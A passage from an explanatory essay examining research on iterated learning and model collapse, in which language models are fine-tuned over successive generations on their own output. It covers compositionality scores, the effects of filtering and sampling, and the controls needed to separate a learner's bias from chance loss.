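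To apply the argument to language models, the researchers assume that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian and that the model in effect picks the most probable hypothesis before it answers. The second assumption is reasonable when the examples leave little doubt. But when they leave two hypotheses at 60% and 40%, a Bayesian prediction averages over both rather than choosing the more probable one. The failures on the martingale test also count against the first assumption.

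The argument is looser for models that update their weights. Ren and colleagues note that the training methods they consider make a predecessor's output more probable, so training should favour hypotheses that could have generated it. This argument gives the direction of the update but not its size, which determines where a chain settles.

The first experiment used a puzzle in which certain objects turn on a light. A model read a few observations, such as "B alone: off", and stated a rule for what each object does. It then used the rule to produce new observations for the next generation. The researchers ran this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, and report that their experiments support the predictions. In the puzzle, the models learned only from prompts, so it tests the theory on models with fixed weights, not on successive rounds of training.

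### Ten generations of language models

The 2026 preprint *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes chains that do change the weights. The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on that text. They ran each condition five times with different random seeds.

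One measure was a compositionality score, which is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are similar in both respects. Human-written text scored 0.43, and the table gives the scores for LLaMA-2. The "regular" starting text came from an artificial grammar without irregular forms.

| Starting text | Text passed on | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
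|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | All of it | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Regular | All of it | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Natural | A random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Natural | The best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The preprint's main argument for iterated learning is that the score rose and then fell, whereas ordinary degradation would only lower it. The rise from natural text might only reflect the removal of irregularities, so the regular text served as a control. The score still rose from the regular text, but by 0.02 instead of 0.06, so removing irregularities could account for most of the original rise. The prediction of a rise and fall also comes from a further theory, not from the convergence theorem. Under that theory, learning favours compressed languages and only the need to communicate keeps them expressive.

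The similar scores at generation 10 are more relevant to measuring a prior. The gap between the two starting texts shrank from 0.11 to 0.07 and then to 0.02, as expected if the starting data were losing influence. But both chains' scores were still falling. The score for the chain that started from natural text dropped by 0.07 over the last three generations. The preprint estimates that each generation's change is about 16% smaller than the one before. If that applies to this score, it would fall by roughly another 0.10 and settle near 0.21.

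Very different texts can also have the same score, so matching scores don't show that the two bodies of text are alike. And because both chains started above their final value, any process that degrades sentence structure would bring them closer together, whether or not the learner is biased towards the result. Chains that started below 0.3 and rose would be much better evidence that the learner pulls text towards a particular level.

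The two models also ended close together. Mistral scored 0.34 from both kinds of text. The learners may share a bias, or the procedure may lower the score in the same way for any learner. The five runs don't show which explanation is right. In each condition, they started from the same pretrained weights, so their close agreement only shows that the result is repeatable with that model. According to the preprint, larger models still need testing.

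### What filtering does

A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose the best 70% of passages by scoring each on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether it survived summarising. This filter kept the compositionality score up, whereas discarding 30% at random made almost no difference. A scoring model from a different family, Flan-T5-XL, gave nearly the same final score (0.47), so the effect doesn't depend on one model's bias towards text like its own.

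Filtering also changes what we can infer about the learner from a chain. In the two-hypothesis chain with a prior of 0.7 for A, suppose a filter rejects half of the "b" data and replaces each rejected datum with a new draw. A learner that holds A now passes on "a" 89% of the time instead of 80%, and a learner that holds B does so 33% of the time instead of 20%. A's long-run share rises from 0.70 to 0.78, whereas a filter that rejects data at random leaves it at 0.70. The end point of a filtered chain therefore reflects the filter's bias as well as the learner's. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues use a task to rule out hypotheses, the end point also reflects the task.

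### Model collapse without a bias

Models degrade when they train on generated data, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called model collapse. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) describes how improbable events disappear first and the output narrows towards what was already common. In one of her earlier machine translation experiments, the French feminine plural "présidentes" vanished.

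Chance alone can cause losses like this. Suppose a learner has no bias toward any form and reproduces the proportions in its training text exactly. If a form appears in one passage in 50,000, a sample of 50,000 passages will miss it 37% of the time. The next learner then never encounters the form and can't pass it on.

| Expected passages with the form | Lost after one generation | Lost within ten generations |
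|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never |

The preprint reports a similar pattern in 50 sentence constructions, divided into four groups by frequency. After ten generations, the rarest group kept 32% of its diversity and the most common group kept 88%. The preprint argues that the exact shape of this decline matches how people regularise language, but an unbiased learner would lose diversity in the same order.

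The sampling settings can narrow the text further. The researchers normally sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours probable words. If one phrase is twice as probable as another, this raises the odds to about 2.4 to 1. If each learner copied the new odds exactly and was sampled in the same way, the odds would reach more than 600 to 1 after ten generations. The researchers also used a cut-off that discards the least probable words at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. Both effects can occur even if the learner has no bias. The final compositionality score rose with temperature, from 0.24 at 0.5 to 0.31 at 0.8 and 0.37 at 1.0. The researchers interpret this as a difference in how fast the chains change, but after ten generations it could equally be a difference in the end points they are approaching.

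Other results are harder to explain by chance. The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and the models began to write "swimmed" and "goed". Although random sampling can remove "swam" from a text, it can't add forms like "swimmed" that the text never contained. The models must have got such forms from a general rule or from their pretraining, and both are part of the learner when every generation restarts from the pretrained weights.

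Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, suggest that model collapse in general, which researchers usually regard as drift, is generated text adapting to the preferences of models. Drift and adaptation can occur in the same chain. Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2's continuations of political sentences leaned further to the right over successive generations. The lean kept growing even when measures against collapse worked, and the lean and the collapse were associated with different sets of neurons.

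### Controls that separate bias from chance

A chain needs several comparisons before a researcher can attribute its direction to the learner.

| Control | Points to chance or decoding | Points to the learner's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Starting texts in which different forms are common | The more common form usually wins | The same form wins from every text |
| Different learners trained on the same text | The same losses at the same speed | Different end points |
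| Temperature 1 and no cut-off | The average shift towards common forms stops | The shift continues |
| Original data kept in every generation | The change stops | A smaller shift remains |

Starting texts are most informative when the form favored by the suspected bias is rare in them. Suppose the starting text uses "swimmed" 20% of the time and "swam" 80%. If unbiased copying continued until only one form was left, "swimmed" would win in 20% of chains. The chance of its winning in all five of five chains would be about 0.03%, so even five chains could reveal a strong bias. They would provide little evidence about a weak one, since two wins out of five could easily happen without any bias.

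Keeping the original data brings back rare forms that a sample has missed, but the starting point then always influences the chain. If half of every network's flips in the restarted coin chain come from the original source, which gives 80% heads, the average weight settles at 0.64 instead of 0.50. This control can show whether a bias survives when chance losses are prevented, but the end point falls between the learner's bias and the original data.

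The preprint tests two starting texts, two learners and three temperatures, though both learners gave similar results and neither starting text worked against the direction of change. Using a random 70% of the text made little difference, but a tenfold cut, to 5,000 passages, made the compositionality score peak sooner. The earlier peak fits iterated learning, but smaller samples would also make chance losses happen faster.

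### Direction or strength

Even a chain that passes these controls may not measure a prior. The restarted coin network always starts with a weight of 0.5, and its long-run average weight is 0.5 however many flips each generation receives. But the long-run standard deviation rises from 0.14 with ten flips per generation to 0.22 with twenty, whereas for a chain of Bayesian samplers it would be the same in both cases. The coin network's chain correctly shows the direction of the learner's bias, but its long-run distribution doesn't correspond to any fixed prior.

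The experiments on larger networks support the same limited reading. The quantifier chains revealed a preference for thresholds, but how strongly it appeared depended on the amount of training. The language-model chains revealed a preference for regular verbs, but the share of regular forms after ten generations ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the temperature. The preprint suggests interpreting the state of its chains at generation 10 as the model's implicit prior over language. That interpretation requires fine-tuning to approximate sampling from a posterior, and the preprint acknowledges that nobody has established when it does.

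A more direct test is possible when every generation restarts from the same pretrained model. In Bayesian terms, the text this model writes before any fine-tuning is a sample from its prior. A chain that recovers the prior should therefore end with similar text, given the same prompts and a temperature of 1. If the chain's compositionality score settled well below that of the untuned model's text, the chain would have measured the effect of repeated fine-tuning and sampling rather than the prior.
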